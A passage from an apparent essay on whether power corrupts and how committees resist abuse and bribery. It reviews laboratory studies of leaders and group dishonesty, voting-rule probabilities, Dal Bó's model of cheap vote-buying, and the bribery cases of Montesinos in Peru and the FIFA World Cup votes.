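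Bendahan and colleagues found that honest leaders got worse by about as much as other leaders did, but they started out better and so ended up less corrupt. Across all the leaders, the correlation between honesty and antisocial choices was −0.30 in the first stage and still −0.22 in the last. A committee of honest people would therefore still be better than a committee of dishonest ones, though not as good as its members' earlier conduct suggested. Because only 72 leaders gained power, the study could also have missed a modest protective effect of honesty. The effect of power itself was 0.54 in a simple analysis and 0.30, on the edge of statistical significance, once the researchers added personality, hormones and the other measures.

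Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, repeated the first study's design with 445 students, 177 of whom were leaders. Leaders with more options again made more selfish choices. Having more followers had a less clear effect on conduct, but it did affect how leaders reasoned about moral problems. One problem was whether a doctor should give an overdose of painkillers to a patient in pain, according to a business school's account of the research, CEIBS's *Does power corrupt the mind?*. Leaders with three followers relied less on principles of justice and the common good than leaders with one. The evidence that this shift in reasoning made leaders more selfish with money was only suggestive. It is surprising that having power over two more people in a money game would affect how someone thinks about a dying patient, and the result needs replication.

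### Does power corrupt people or reveal them?

In all these experiments, some leaders behaved well however much power they had. That fits the view that power merely reveals what people already were, which Parul Verma defended with the example of Caligula. In *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues found something close to this in a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment. They measured moral identity, which is how important being a moral person is to someone's self-image. Feeling powerful was associated with more selfish behaviour among people with a weak moral identity and less among those with a strong one.

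If that is right, power makes some people better, and a committee needs the right kind of members more than it needs reluctant ones. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that honesty gave no protection, though moral identity and honesty are different traits, and feeling powerful isn't the same as having power. People who report feeling powerful in a survey may also differ from others in many ways unrelated to power. The Swiss study is the better guide to what power causes because its leaders were appointed at random, but it had too few of them to rule out the protective effect that DeCelles and colleagues report.

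The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes an experiment by Nicole Mead and her colleagues to find out who is most vulnerable to being corrupted by power. In it, 206 people took what they believed were leadership tests. The researchers told all of them that they had scored best, then told half that they would be the boss in a group task. Being the boss made people with high testosterone feel more entitled and more willing to exploit others, which in turn explained a greater willingness to misuse power. It did not have this effect on people with low testosterone.

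The university presents this as evidence that power is harmful in the hands of those who want it most. But Mead and her colleagues measured testosterone, which is at best a rough guide to whether someone wants power. They also measured corruption by asking people what they would be willing to do, not by giving them a chance to do it. And bosses who think they earned their position may react differently from people who know they got it by luck.

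Bendahan and colleagues also measured testosterone, and found that leaders with more of it responded more strongly to power. Their low-testosterone leaders got worse too, unlike Mead's low-testosterone bosses. The estimated effect of power on the growth in antisocial choices was 1.91 for leaders with high testosterone and 0.81 for those with low testosterone. Neither Acton's maxim nor its rival fits these results very well, because power made conduct worse on average, but much worse in some people than in others.

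Leaders who made more antisocial choices than others in the first stage also tended to do so in the last (the correlation was 0.79). More than half of these leaders never gained any power, which probably inflates the correlation, but it still suggests that people who behave badly with a lot of power have often behaved badly with a little. One could therefore give candidates a minor office first and promote only those who behave well, but candidates who knew this would have a reason to fake good behaviour until they were promoted. The students in this study had no such reason, because good behaviour earned them nothing.

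The two views can be combined if, as Guinote and Chen argue, power magnifies the "active self", meaning whichever goals and concerns are on a person's mind. These may come from her character or from the situation. In *Power can increase but also decrease cheating* (2024), Lamprinakos and colleagues similarly report that the effect of power on cheating depends on which thoughts it makes people more confident in. On this view, an unselected official has no fixed level of corruptibility. Power may make her serve the public more energetically if her staff and colleagues talk constantly about the public, or make her greedy if they talk about what they are owed. Choosing officials by lottery does not control what the people around them talk about.

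### Experiments that failed to replicate

Much of the older research used power priming instead of giving people actual power. Researchers asked people to recall a time when they had power over someone, or exposed them to words associated with power, and then observed what they did. This method is cheap and lets researchers assign the experience at random, but several of the results have not held up.

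*Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* reports three preregistered studies, with hypotheses and methods set in advance. The researchers expected people who felt powerful to care less about their reputations. In the first two studies, priming did not affect concern for reputation, but it also did not make people feel more powerful, so these studies can't show what a sense of power does. FORRT's *From Power to Inaction*, an entry in an atlas of replications, also records a failed attempt to reproduce an experiment on how power interacts with mixed feelings, though it was the only attempt on record and came from a student project.

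Defenders of the method can point to *Ease of retrieval moderates the effects of power* (Lammers, Dubois and colleagues, 2017). In its four experiments, priming had less effect, or even the opposite effect, on people who found it hard to recall having power. This held for confidence, disobedience and unethical behaviour, whether the researchers measured ease of recall or manipulated it. It may well explain some of the method's failures. But if the method works only on people who easily recall having power, it is a poor way of finding out what power would do to someone who has never had any.

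Participants may also guess what the researchers expect. The belief that powerful people behave badly is common. In the first of the four preregistered studies in *Exploring Negative Beliefs About Power*, participants rated how typical behaviour such as lying and cheating was of other people, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.74 for powerful people and 3.61 for powerless ones. Someone who has just written about being powerful may then act the way she thinks powerful people act. Bendahan and colleagues avoided much of this problem by never mentioning power to their leaders and paying them according to what they chose.

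### What the pooled studies add

In *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), Tyler Sabey and colleagues pooled 813 samples, with 269,534 participants in all, and found good support for the theory. Power was more strongly linked to the pursuit of rewards than to reduced caution, and it affected behaviour mostly through emotion rather than thought. According to *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), powerful people were more likely to help others and speak up, but also to be aggressive, take risky decisions and commit sexual harassment.

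Sabey compares power to caffeine and concludes that it enhances whatever is already there. His results fit that conclusion, but they would also fit if power made everyone more active, so that the same people both helped more and bullied more. If power amplifies character, choosing committee members carefully could prevent most of the harm. But if it makes everyone more active, even well-chosen members will do some harm that they would not have done before.

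Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 106 results from 48 papers in which people had a temporary sense of power, and found no significant overall effect on helping. The effect varied with how visible the helpful act was to others. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about power, from a study of help that did nothing for the helper's own standing. One possible reason for the disagreement with Sabey's results is that helpful people may be more likely to gain power in the first place, which would be another selection effect.

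Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, separated the power people have from the power they feel. Across 261 results, felt power predicted behaviour better. A higher position made people bolder by making them feel powerful, but it also directly made them more restrained, perhaps because they felt responsible or knew that others were watching. The same office could therefore make one holder reckless and another cautious, depending on how powerful each of them feels.

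### From student leaders to real office holders

The Swiss leaders were students dividing modest sums for a short time, which may have made them look better or worse than real office holders. Nobody could catch or punish them, whereas most real leaders consider that risk before they act, as Bendahan and colleagues point out. The researchers had also included antisocial options among the choices, so picking one may have felt more like playing a game than betraying a trust. In these respects, the experiments probably overstate how often ordinary people would abuse a real office.

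On the other hand, nobody in these studies could use power to get more of it, so they are about private gain and provide almost no evidence about seizing power. The second study paid leaders about $59 on average, far less than a head of government could take. Nor did anyone hold power long enough to gather flatterers, lose touch with old friends or commit crimes they needed to conceal. Someone with crimes to conceal has a reason to keep power even if she never wanted it. Some people expect that rulers might instead become more generous over the long run, because a ruler who felt completely secure would have less to fear. An experiment that ends the same day can't test either possibility.

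Each leader in the experiments held power alone, so the results measure the risk from one unselected person rather than from a committee of such people. They still suggest one advantage of dividing power that doesn't depend on members watching one another. If people behave worse as their power grows, each committee member may be less corrupted than a sole ruler because each has less power. But this advantage could be small if Wei and Jiao are right that how powerful people feel matters more than how much power they have. One of seven people who jointly govern a country may feel far more powerful than a student with three followers and four options.

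## Voting rules, vetoes and bribes

The leaders in the Swiss experiments could take their followers' money as soon as they decided to. A committee member who wants to do something similar needs enough colleagues to vote for it. How much this protects everyone else depends on how many votes the rule requires, how willing each member is, and whether an outsider can pay members to change their votes.

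### One member or five

Suppose someone proposes an abuse to a committee of five, such as awarding a contract to the members' friends. Each member supports it with probability *p*, independently of the others, and three votes are enough to pass it. There are ten ways to choose three supporters from five members, five ways to choose four, and one way to choose all five. The chance that the abuse passes is therefore

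*P* = 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

If *p* is 0.20, this comes to 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003, or about 0.058.

Suppose an unselected person would support the abuse with probability 0.20 and a power-seeker with probability 0.40. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and they surely vary with the temptation, but they are enough to fill in the four cases.

| Risk of abuse | Sought the power | Did not seek it |
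|---|---|---|
| One holder | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Majority of five | 0.317 | 0.058 |

On these numbers, a committee of unselected people is much safer than a lone power-seeker, but the benefit of having several members depends on who they are. Replacing one unselected person with five lowers the risk by 0.142, while replacing one power-seeker with five lowers it by only 0.083. Power-seekers are twice as dangerous as unselected people when they hold power alone, and more than five times as dangerous in committees of five. Choosing members well is therefore still necessary when a committee votes and, if anything, matters more than when one person decides.

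Most real committees would include both power-seekers and unselected people. One power-seeker among four unselected people raises the risk from 0.058 to 0.089, two raise it to 0.131, and three to 0.185. These figures probably understate the risk because they account only for power-seekers' votes, and a member who badly wants something will also argue for it and trade favours to get it.

Such a member can also keep trying. If the same proposal came up every month and five unselected members decided afresh each time, it would have a slightly better than even chance of passing within a year. The real risk would be lower, because someone who refuses in January will usually refuse in February. Still, a rule that keeps rejected proposals off the agenda for a while seems worth having.

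### When most members would do wrong

The calculation applies the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If a group votes on a question that has a right answer, and each member is independently more than 50% likely to be right, a majority is more likely to be right than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each member is less than 50% likely to be right, a majority is less likely to be right than a single member, and adding people lowers its chance further. Condorcet was thinking of honest mistakes, but the arithmetic is the same when people knowingly vote for something wrong.

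If each member would support an abuse with probability 0.60, a five-member committee voting by majority rule approves it with probability 0.683, and an eleven-member committee with probability 0.753. If that probability is 0.20, going from five members to eleven cuts the risk of approval from 0.058 to about 0.012.

The share of unselected people who abuse power can exceed one half. Among the Swiss leaders, the estimated share who took money at their followers' expense ranged from 39% with the least power to 78% with the most. If five such people voted the way they had acted alone, a majority would approve the taking about 30% of the time at the lower level of power and about 93% of the time at the higher. Those leaders kept the gains for themselves, so members who had to share them might vote differently. But the example shows how a committee could be less likely than one person to abuse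 power when the temptation is small, and more likely when it is large. Temptation is probably greatest when an abuse would reward every member, as when a committee votes on its own pay.

### When members vote alike

These figures assume that members decide independently, which colleagues who share a staff and a patron rarely do. Suppose that half the time all five act as one, supporting the abuse with probability 0.20, and the rest of the time they decide separately. The risk is then

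0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.058 = 0.129

This is more than double the risk with independent members, though still below the 0.20 for one person. Voting alike can remove the benefit of having a committee, but it can't by itself make the committee more corruptible than one of its members.

Members' influence on one another can make a committee more corruptible than one person, because it may change how willing each member is to approve an abuse as well as how closely their votes agree. If talking to colleagues raised each member's willingness from 0.20 to about 0.33, a majority of five would approve the abuse 20% of the time, making the committee no safer than one person deciding alone. At 0.40, the committee would be clearly worse. If discussion lowered each member's willingness to 0.10, the risk would fall below 1%. Experiments on how members influence one another are needed to show whether groups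 make their members better or worse.

### What a veto costs

Requiring more votes makes abuse harder, but it also blocks good proposals. If all five members must agree, each has a veto, and an abuse that each would support with probability 0.20 passes about three times in 10,000. The last column below shows what happens to an action the committee ought to take, such as stopping payments to a fraudulent contractor, if each member backs it with probability 0.80.

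| Votes needed out of five | Abuse passes, unselected members | Abuse passes, power-seekers | Needed action passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 92% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 26% | 66% | 99% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 32% | 94% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 8.7% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 1.0% | 33% |

The best rule depends on how bad an abuse is compared with a failure to act. Suppose the committee consists of unselected people and faces equal numbers of abuses and needed actions. Requiring four votes instead of three is then worthwhile only if an abuse does more than four times as much harm as a blocked action. Requiring all five instead of four is worthwhile only if it does more than 64 times as much. Few abuses of ordinary office are that bad. A permanent seizure of power might be, so a committee could sensibly require unanimity for irreversible steps and a simple majority for everything else.

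A veto protects people only if the default outcome (what happens if the committee fails to agree) is safe. If the chairman is already stealing, for example, a unanimity rule lets him block his own removal. An outsider who benefits from the way things are needs only one ally on such a committee, and a member who cares only about money can charge for letting any proposal through.

### Buying a committee for almost nothing

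*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2004, published 2007) showed that bribing five people may cost much less than bribing one. Its example is a property developer who wants to buy a shared green from three neighbours at a price that is bad for them. The developer's method also works on a committee of five.

Suppose a measure would cost each of the five members 100, and three votes will pass it. Without bribes, they would all vote against it. An outsider who wants it to pass privately offers each member a penny for a yes vote, plus 100 if that vote is pivotal, meaning that the measure would have failed without it. Each member can then work out his payoff, which is the bribe minus any harm from the measure.

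| How many of the other four vote yes | He votes no | He votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| None or one (the measure fails either way) | 0 | +0.01 |
| Two (his vote decides) | 0 | −100 + 100.01 = +0.01 |
| Three or four (the measure passes either way) | −100 | −100 + 0.01 = −99.99 |

Voting yes leaves him a penny better off in every row, so he should do it whatever he expects from the others. All five members reason this way and vote yes. The measure passes five to none, so nobody's vote is pivotal and the outsider owes only five pennies, while the members lose 500 between them.

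A single decision-maker would have refused any offer below 100, since his decision would always be pivotal. Dividing the decision made it cheaper to buy, because each member has only a small say in whether he suffers the harm and will sell that say for very little. Dal Bó proved that such cheap bribery is possible for a committee of any size and any voting rule short of unanimity. If all five must agree, every yes vote is pivotal, and the outsider has to pay 500.

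Dal Bó suggests that cheap capture may help explain why some interest groups receive favours worth far more than they spend on politics. He cites American figures that put the average ratio at around 10,000 to one. These figures are weak evidence for his mechanism, because politicians may have granted the favours for reasons other than the groups' spending.

### What raises the price

The nearly free bribe depends on several assumptions, and each of them points to a possible defence.

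The outsider must be able to keep her promise, and the members must believe that she will. If exactly three of them voted yes, all three votes would be pivotal and she would owe 300, so she must look able to pay that much even though she expects to pay almost nothing. Dal Bó argues that a large company that deals with one legislature after another could build a reputation for keeping its promises. A stranger making an illegal offer would find this harder, and a member who thought she might cheat would want cash in advance.

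The briber must also be able to see how everyone voted, or she can't tell whose vote was pivotal. Dal Bó calls being able to reward decisive votes differently a key condition of his result. Under a secret ballot, she sees only whether the measure passed, so she has to make her payments depend on that. To be confident of winning, she must fully compensate a majority, which costs just over 300 for a committee of five. The cost is the same if she can see the votes but can make only simple offers, such as a fixed sum for each yes vote.

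A secret ballot therefore makes bribery much more expensive but not impossible. The outsider pays three members a little over 100 each, and the other two lose 100 each and get nothing. If the measure is worth 400 to her, she will buy the votes, even though passing it costs the five members 500 in total, not counting the bribes.

Members must also care only about the result, not how they vote. Suppose instead that each member would want 20 to make up for voting yes, whatever the result, because it troubles his conscience or angers the people who chose him. Pennies are then no longer enough. The outsider could pay three members just over 120 each, but she spends less if she pays four of them just over 20 each and promises 100 more for any pivotal vote. Because the measure needs only three votes, none of the four is pivotal, so she spends about 80 and pays no one for the harm the measure does.

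Secrecy and accountability can conflict, since voters can't punish a representative whose vote they can't see. Dal Bó considers a public that replaces the whole committee if a bad measure passes by secret ballot, but only the guilty members if the votes are public. With a seat worth 20 to each member, bribing our committee of five would cost about 80 if votes were public and 360 if they were secret. In his three-member version, bribery costs the outsider as much under public voting as under secret voting only if a seat is worth at least twice what a member loses from the measure itself. But public voting also lets voters remove corrupt representatives over time and keep the honest ones.

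He concludes that votes should stay secret unless the pressure on individual members is both strong and well informed. This suggests that a committee chosen by lot should usually vote in secret. Its members don't answer to voters or stand for reelection, so little besides conscience would deter them from voting yes in public. But secrecy makes it harder for colleagues or investigators to find out who took a bribe.

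In Dal Bó's model, the members can't protect themselves just by promising one another to vote no, because each would still gain a penny by breaking the promise. They would need an enforceable agreement, such as one with a heavy fine for voting yes. Dal Bó thinks this may be one reason politicians form disciplined parties. But a group that can punish its members for taking a bribe can also punish them for refusing to join in an abuse.

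Another defence is to let members change the voting rule after they have heard the offers. Suppose that, before voting on the measure, the committee votes secretly on whether to require unanimity. The outsider now has to pay enough members to block this change. If one member can impose unanimity alone, the outsider must pay all five, at a cost of 500. In Dal Bó's scheme, the cost falls to 300 if the change needs three votes, and to 100 if it needs all five. Letting one member impose unanimity protects best against bribery, but it gives every member a veto over everything, and Dal Bó accepts that no real committee could work that way.

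### Rival buyers

Dal Bó's outsider has no competitors. In Groseclose and Snyder's *Buying Supermajorities* (1996), two vote buyers move in turn, and the losing side always gets a last chance to break up the winner's coalition. Buying more votes than necessary can then be cheaper than buying a bare majority.

For example, suppose five members have no opinion about a measure, and an opponent will spend up to 100 to stop it after the supporter has made her offers. If the supporter buys three votes, the opponent needs to win back only one, so the supporter must pay each of the three 100, or 300 in all. If she buys four, the opponent must win back two, so 50 each is enough and the total falls to 200. If she buys all five, the opponent must win back three, so about 33 each is enough and the total falls to 167.

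Here the supporter buys spare votes to force a rival to spend more, whereas Dal Bó's outsider bought them to make sure that no vote was pivotal. Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, corrected one of the conditions that Groseclose and Snyder gave for when a bare majority is cheapest, but buying extra votes can still save money.

Competition between buyers also partly restores the ordinary intuition that more people cost more to bribe. A single official facing the same two buyers would cost the supporter 100, while the committee of five costs her 167. But this protection exists only if someone is willing to bid against the abuse. The people it would harm are often numerous and poorly organised, and may not know that anyone is buying votes. Dal Bó notes that a buyer can still capture a committee for almost nothing if entering the contest costs potential rivals even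 a little.

### What Montesinos paid

Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori, kept rare records of bribing a legislature. He demanded receipts and signed contracts from the people he bribed and filmed many of the meetings. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare the bribes paid to politicians, judges and television channels between 1998 and 2000.

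| | Typical monthly bribe | Estimated monthly total | How many he needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 | Ten opposition members |
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 in the higher courts | About $250,000 | Three of five on the Supreme Court |
| Television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the three that received regular cash | Over $3 million | Every widely watched channel |

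After the 2000 election, Fujimori's party had 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, ten short of a majority. Montesinos bribed twelve opposition members to join it, two more than he needed. He paid five others to stay in their own parties and inform for him. With 63 votes, the government could lose any one member and keep its majority, so none of the twelve could demand more money by threatening to leave. McMillan and Zoido argue that he paid politicians and judges only a little more than the value they put on their reputations.

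This is close to what Dal Bó's model implies for members who suffer personally for voting wrongly. The buyer secures more votes than he needs and compensates each member for the harm to that member, but not for the harm to the country. Montesinos bought a majority in a national legislature for less than a fifth of what he paid one television channel.

Television was different because Montesinos needed all the popular channels to keep quiet. Any one channel could expose him, however many others he had bribed. In effect, each owner had a veto, like a member of a committee that must be unanimous, and could therefore demand a large bribe. The one news channel he hadn't bribed was a small cable station, and in September 2000 it repeatedly broadcast a video of him paying an opposition congressman, Alberto Kouri. Other channels followed, and the government soon collapsed.

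Voting rules probably explain only part of the difference in price. The television owners were richer than the judges and politicians, so small sums may not have interested them, although several of their companies were deep in debt. McMillan and Zoido also think Montesinos had more to lose from television, because millions of people learn of a crime from a broadcast and each knows that the others have heard.

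Some of the details fit the models badly. Nobody seems to have received a token payment with a promise of more if their vote proved pivotal. Montesinos paid the politicians in cash every month, as one would expect if he wanted lasting obedience and they didn't trust him to pay later. He also paid several members of Fujimori's own party, who should have needed no persuading. Besides bribery, he used blackmail. By 1997 most judges held provisional posts and the government could dismiss them, so fear may have made them accept smaller bribes.

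The evidence is stronger for some payments than for others. The video shows Montesinos handing $15,000 to Kouri, who said it was a loan. Federico Salas, Fujimori's last prime minister, confessed to taking an extra $30,000 a month. Other figures rest on receipts, or on the word of Montesinos or his bookkeeper. McMillan and Zoido had incomplete data for the judges and call their total a guess. Even if that total is off by a factor of two, the courts and the Congress each cost far less to bribe than television.

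Peru is only one case, and its politicians had competed for their seats, so it gives little evidence of how much it would cost to bribe a committee chosen by lot. But it shows that a body of 120 people can be cheap to control if the buyer needs only some of them and can choose whom to approach.

### The votes for the World Cup

FIFA, the governing body of world football, left some of the most valuable decisions in sport to its executive committee, which had a president and 23 other members appointed by the continental football confederations. On 2 December 2010, the committee chose Russia to host the men's World Cup in 2018 and Qatar to host it in 2022. The members voted by secret ballot. In Dal Bó's model, a secret ballot prevents a briber from buying the committee's decision for almost nothing, but it doesn't rule out bribery.

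The clearest evidence of a bribe for a vote comes from an earlier contest, between Morocco and France in 1992, to host the 1998 World Cup. According to the charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America against Charles Blazer*, Blazer, an American football official, was in Morocco when a representative of its bid offered a committee member money for his secret vote. The member accepted and the bribe was paid, but France won. Blazer pleaded guilty in 2013 and admitted helping to arrange the bribe.

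A secret ballot didn't stop Morocco's representative from trying to buy a vote, but it made the bribe a poor purchase because the Moroccans couldn't check whether the member had voted as he promised. Secrecy protects a committee partly because bribers can't rely on corrupt members, who can even sell the same vote to two bidders.

Most of what is public about the 2010 votes consists of allegations. In an indictment unsealed in April 2020, American prosecutors alleged that Jack Warner of Trinidad and Tobago, who led the confederation for North and Central America and the Caribbean, received $5 million to vote for Russia, according to Inquirer Sports' *US prosecutors allege bribes in 2018, 2022 World Cup votes*. They also alleged that three South American members, Ricardo Teixeira, Nicolás Leoz and one they did not name, took bribes to vote for Qatar. Warner has always denied wrongdoing, and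 both the Russian and Qatari bids have always denied paying bribes (RNZ, 2020).

Even if the allegations about Qatar are true, they don't show that bribes decided the result. Qatar beat the United States by 14 votes to 8 in the last round. If the three South Americans had all voted for the United States, that round would have ended in an 11 to 11 tie, not a US win. The earlier rounds might also have gone differently.

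If the sum alleged for Warner is right, one secret vote at FIFA cost far more than a year's control of a Peruvian congressman. Dal Bó's model would predict a higher price for the secret vote, since a congressman who changes parties does so publicly. But prices at FIFA would probably have been high under any voting rule, because a World Cup is worth so much to the host and there were so few voters.

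French prosecutors allege a subtler scheme that left one seat on the committee empty. FIFA had suspended Reynald Temarii of Tahiti, who represented the Oceania confederation. Tahiti Infos' *Mondial-2022 au Qatar* (2026) explains that the confederation could send a replacement only if Temarii accepted his suspension without appealing. He first accepted it, then appealed the day before the vote. The replacement would have voted for Australia rather than Qatar, according to The Straits Times' *French prosecutor wants ex-Asian football chief Bin Hammam tried*.

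The prosecutors say Mohammed Bin Hammam, a Qatari who then led the Asian confederation, encouraged the appeal and later paid Temarii's legal costs of €305,000. In August 2026, they asked for both men and two others to stand trial on charges connected with the appeal, and an investigating judge must decide whether the case goes to trial. Temarii said in 2022 that he was the victim of a fraud, and lawyers for the other two defendants reject the accusations against them.

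Whatever the courts decide, the case exposes a weakness that the models miss because they take the number of voters as fixed. An outsider who can't buy a member's vote may be able to keep him away. This achieves nothing if a measure needs three votes from a committee of five, because it still needs three when an opponent is absent. But if it needs a majority of those present, removing two opponents cuts the requirement from three votes to two. Rules about suspension, replacement and quorum therefore need as much care as the voting rule.

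Persuasion by governments is even harder to classify. French investigators are also examining a lunch at the Élysée Palace in November 2010, attended by President Nicolas Sarkozy, Qatar's crown prince and Michel Platini, who led European football and supported Qatar in the vote. Neither Sarkozy nor Platini faces charges (Gallagher, 2026, *Sarkozy office searched in Qatar World Cup investigation*). Jérôme Valcke, a former FIFA secretary-general, said that he was not accusing either man of corruption, but that "the Europeans clearly changed their minds" after the lunch. If he is right, several votes moved together, and an outsider had to win over fewer people than voted.

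## How committee members change one another's conduct

Committee members usually talk before they vote, and even moderate pressure to act wrongly in that discussion is enough to cancel the benefit of having several votes. Members could behave better because they have to propose anything improper in front of colleagues, or worse if a colleague supplies an excuse or goes first.

Many of the experiments on how group members affect one another's honesty use a die-roll task like the one Hanna and Wang gave students in India, in which people can earn more by lying. The rise in lying when people decide after talking in a group instead of alone is called the dishonesty shift. None of the participants had sought or won an office, so these experiments compare one unselected person with several. The Swiss experiments on lone leaders could not test this half of the claim about committees.

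### Honest people who lied together

In *I Lie?*, Kocher, Schudy and Spantig (2016) showed 273 people in Munich a video of a die roll and asked them to type in the number they had seen. Reporting a number from one to five earned €2 a point, and reporting a six earned nothing. A computer had picked the video, so the researchers knew who was lying, but they didn't punish anyone.

Everyone did the task three times, working alone in the first and last rounds. In the second round, 39 people worked alone again, while the others worked in 78 groups of three. Members of a group saw the same video, could chat anonymously for up to five minutes, and then each privately entered a number. In half of the groups, members earned money only if all three entered the same number. In the other half, each member's pay depended only on her own entry.

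| Second round | Lied in round 1 (alone) | Lied in round 2 | Lied in round 3 (alone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 30.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| In a group, paid jointly | Between 31% and 41% | 89.7% | 82.1% |
| In a group, paid separately | Between 31% and 41% | 86.3% | 84.6% |

People lied significantly more in groups than alone, and whether they had to agree made almost no difference. Adding up votes can't explain the increase. If three people each lied with probability 0.615 and didn't influence one another, a majority would lie about 67% of the time and all three about 23%. But all three members lied in 35 of the 39 jointly paid groups and in 30 of the 39 separately paid ones.

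Dishonest members can't explain all the lying in groups, because members who had been honest often lied too. In groups whose three members had all been honest in the first round, 92% of members lied in the second if their pay was joint, and 79% if it was separate. Some of them had seen a five in the first round and so had no reason to lie then. Without them, the figures are still 83% and 67%, though these come from only six and seven groups. People who had been honest often lied when they were alone as well. Of the 27 lone participants who were honest in the first round, the totals imply that at least 12 lied in the second. That minimum of 44% is much lower than 92% or 79%.

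Discussion explains only part of the lying in the groups. Participants who worked alone also lied twice as often in the second round as in the first, so discussion accounts for only about 25 to 28 percentage points of the groups' lying. By the third round, people who had always worked alone lied nearly as often as the others, and the remaining differences were not statistically significant. Perhaps discussion led people to lie sooner, and many would eventually have done so on their own.

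Kocher and colleagues considered a version of this objection, in which people gradually learn that nothing happens to liars and groups learn it faster. They replied that 74% of the groups never mentioned any consequences of lying. This is good evidence against the idea that members reassured one another about punishment, but it doesn't show how long the gap between groups and individuals would last, which matters when someone holds office for years.

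### What the members told one another

Groups might have lied more only because their members had more time to think of excuses. To check this, the researchers gave another 39 people five minutes to write down their thoughts before entering a number in the second round. About 67% of them lied, close to the rate for people who had not written anything and well below the rate for groups. Yet they had come up with reasons for lying at least as often as the groups did, which suggests that an excuse works better when somebody else accepts it.

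Four assistants who did not know the purpose of the study read the chats. They found an explicit argument for lying in 40 of the 78 groups and an explicit argument for honesty in 19. Thirteen groups' chats contained both. The most common argument for lying was that it paid more.

But in 32 groups, nobody argued for lying or for honesty. Since only seven of the 78 groups were entirely honest, at least 25 of these 32 must have included a liar. Many groups therefore seem to have needed no justification to lie, and it may have been enough that someone suggested a number and nobody objected. This fits poorly with the view of Kocher and colleagues that groups become dishonest because their members exchange justifications.

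Arguments for honesty were rarer but were associated with less lying. Members were about 27 percentage points less likely to lie if someone in their group had appealed to the rules, and about 8 points less likely if someone had appealed to honesty itself. Neither estimate remained statistically significant after adjusting for whether the member had lied in the first round. Doubts about what the task allowed had a stronger association, and were still linked to 34 points less lying after that adjustment. It may be easier to give way to a colleague who says she is confused than to one who says you are being immoral. However, the arguments were not randomly assigned, and people may have spoken up for honesty mostly in groups that were already inclined to listen.

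The group members also came to think less of other people. Before the second round and again after the third, the researchers paid participants to guess how people in an earlier experiment had reported their rolls. Participants who had stayed alone raised their estimate of the share reporting a five by 13 percentage points. Group members raised theirs by 36 points with joint pay and 31 with separate pay. They had apparently taken two strangers' willingness to lie as evidence about people in general.

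A more recent experiment suggests that this can happen without talk. *Unethical Decisions and Coordination in Groups* (Dato, Feess and colleagues, 2025) found that information and communication each led group members to coordinate more and to be more dishonest overall, though some groups coordinated on telling the truth. Whether groups settled on lying or honesty was correlated with how much their members disliked lying, so who sits on a committee may matter more than the Munich results suggest.

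### Larger groups and different members

If talking together makes people feel that they have permission to lie, a larger group might strengthen that feeling, but it also contains more people who might object. Muehlheusser, Promann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Honesty of Groups* with 1,677 adults in Britain and the United States, divided into 447 groups of two to five. The members saw a die roll, discussed it on a video call, and had ten minutes to agree on a number to report. Each point reported earned every member £0.50, except that a six again earned nothing. If they didn't agree, nobody earned anything from the task.

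The table covers the 363 groups that reached an agreement and could gain by lying. Each figure for a particular mix of men and women comes from only about 20 groups.

| Group size | All groups that lied | All men | One woman, the rest men | All women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 16% | 35% | 9% | 5% |
| Three | 27% | 40% | 15% | 25% |
| Four | 36% | 70% | 25% | 35% |
| Five | 38% | 65% | 30% | 40% |

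Lying rose with group size, and groups of four and five were more than twice as likely to lie as pairs. The smaller differences, such as that between groups of four and five, could easily be due to chance. The trend held after the researchers accounted for members' personalities and reasoning test scores.

These groups were far more honest than those in Munich, where nearly everybody lied. The participants were older, could see one another's faces, and had not already done the task alone, any of which might explain the difference. Nobody in this experiment decided alone what die roll to report, so it shows that groups of five lie more than pairs, but not that they lie more than individuals. Muehlheusser and colleagues describe an earlier study by three of them that found no overall difference between pairs and individuals. If that also held here, groups of four or five would lie more than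 a single person, but this inference combines two experiments that worked differently.

Half of the all-male groups lied, compared with 19% of groups with exactly one woman, and adding women beyond the first made no consistent difference. The woman doesn't seem to have argued the men out of lying, since discussions took no longer than in all-male groups and she usually spoke for less than an equal share of the time. Perhaps the men expected her to refuse and so didn't suggest lying, or perhaps they cared more about looking honest in front of a woman. The researchers propose testing these explanations by letting groups of three decide by majority. Two men could then outvote the woman, so only their concern about looking honest would hold them back.

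Random selection would usually prevent an all-male committee. A committee of five drawn from a population that is half male has about a 3% chance of being all men. But if the committee were drawn from volunteers, and four in five of them were men, it would be all male about a third of the time.

Muehlheusser and colleagues also measured each member's honesty. After the group task, each person took a music quiz that paid £0.50 for getting all six answers right. Some questions were so obscure that people could probably answer them only by looking them up, which the rules forbade, so the researchers counted anyone with a perfect score as a cheater. Groups with no cheaters lied 23% of the time, compared with 30% for groups with one cheater, 38% for two and 52% for three.

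In Munich, the members' earlier honesty had made only a weak difference, perhaps partly because almost all of those groups lied, which left little room for honest members to change the result. The Munich researchers measured honesty before the groups met, while the music quiz came afterwards, so some people may have cheated on the quiz because their group had just lied. Choosing honest members probably helps when the temptation is moderate, but the increase from 23% to 52% may exaggerate how much. Even groups without a single cheater lied almost a quarter of the time.

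### Shared guilt

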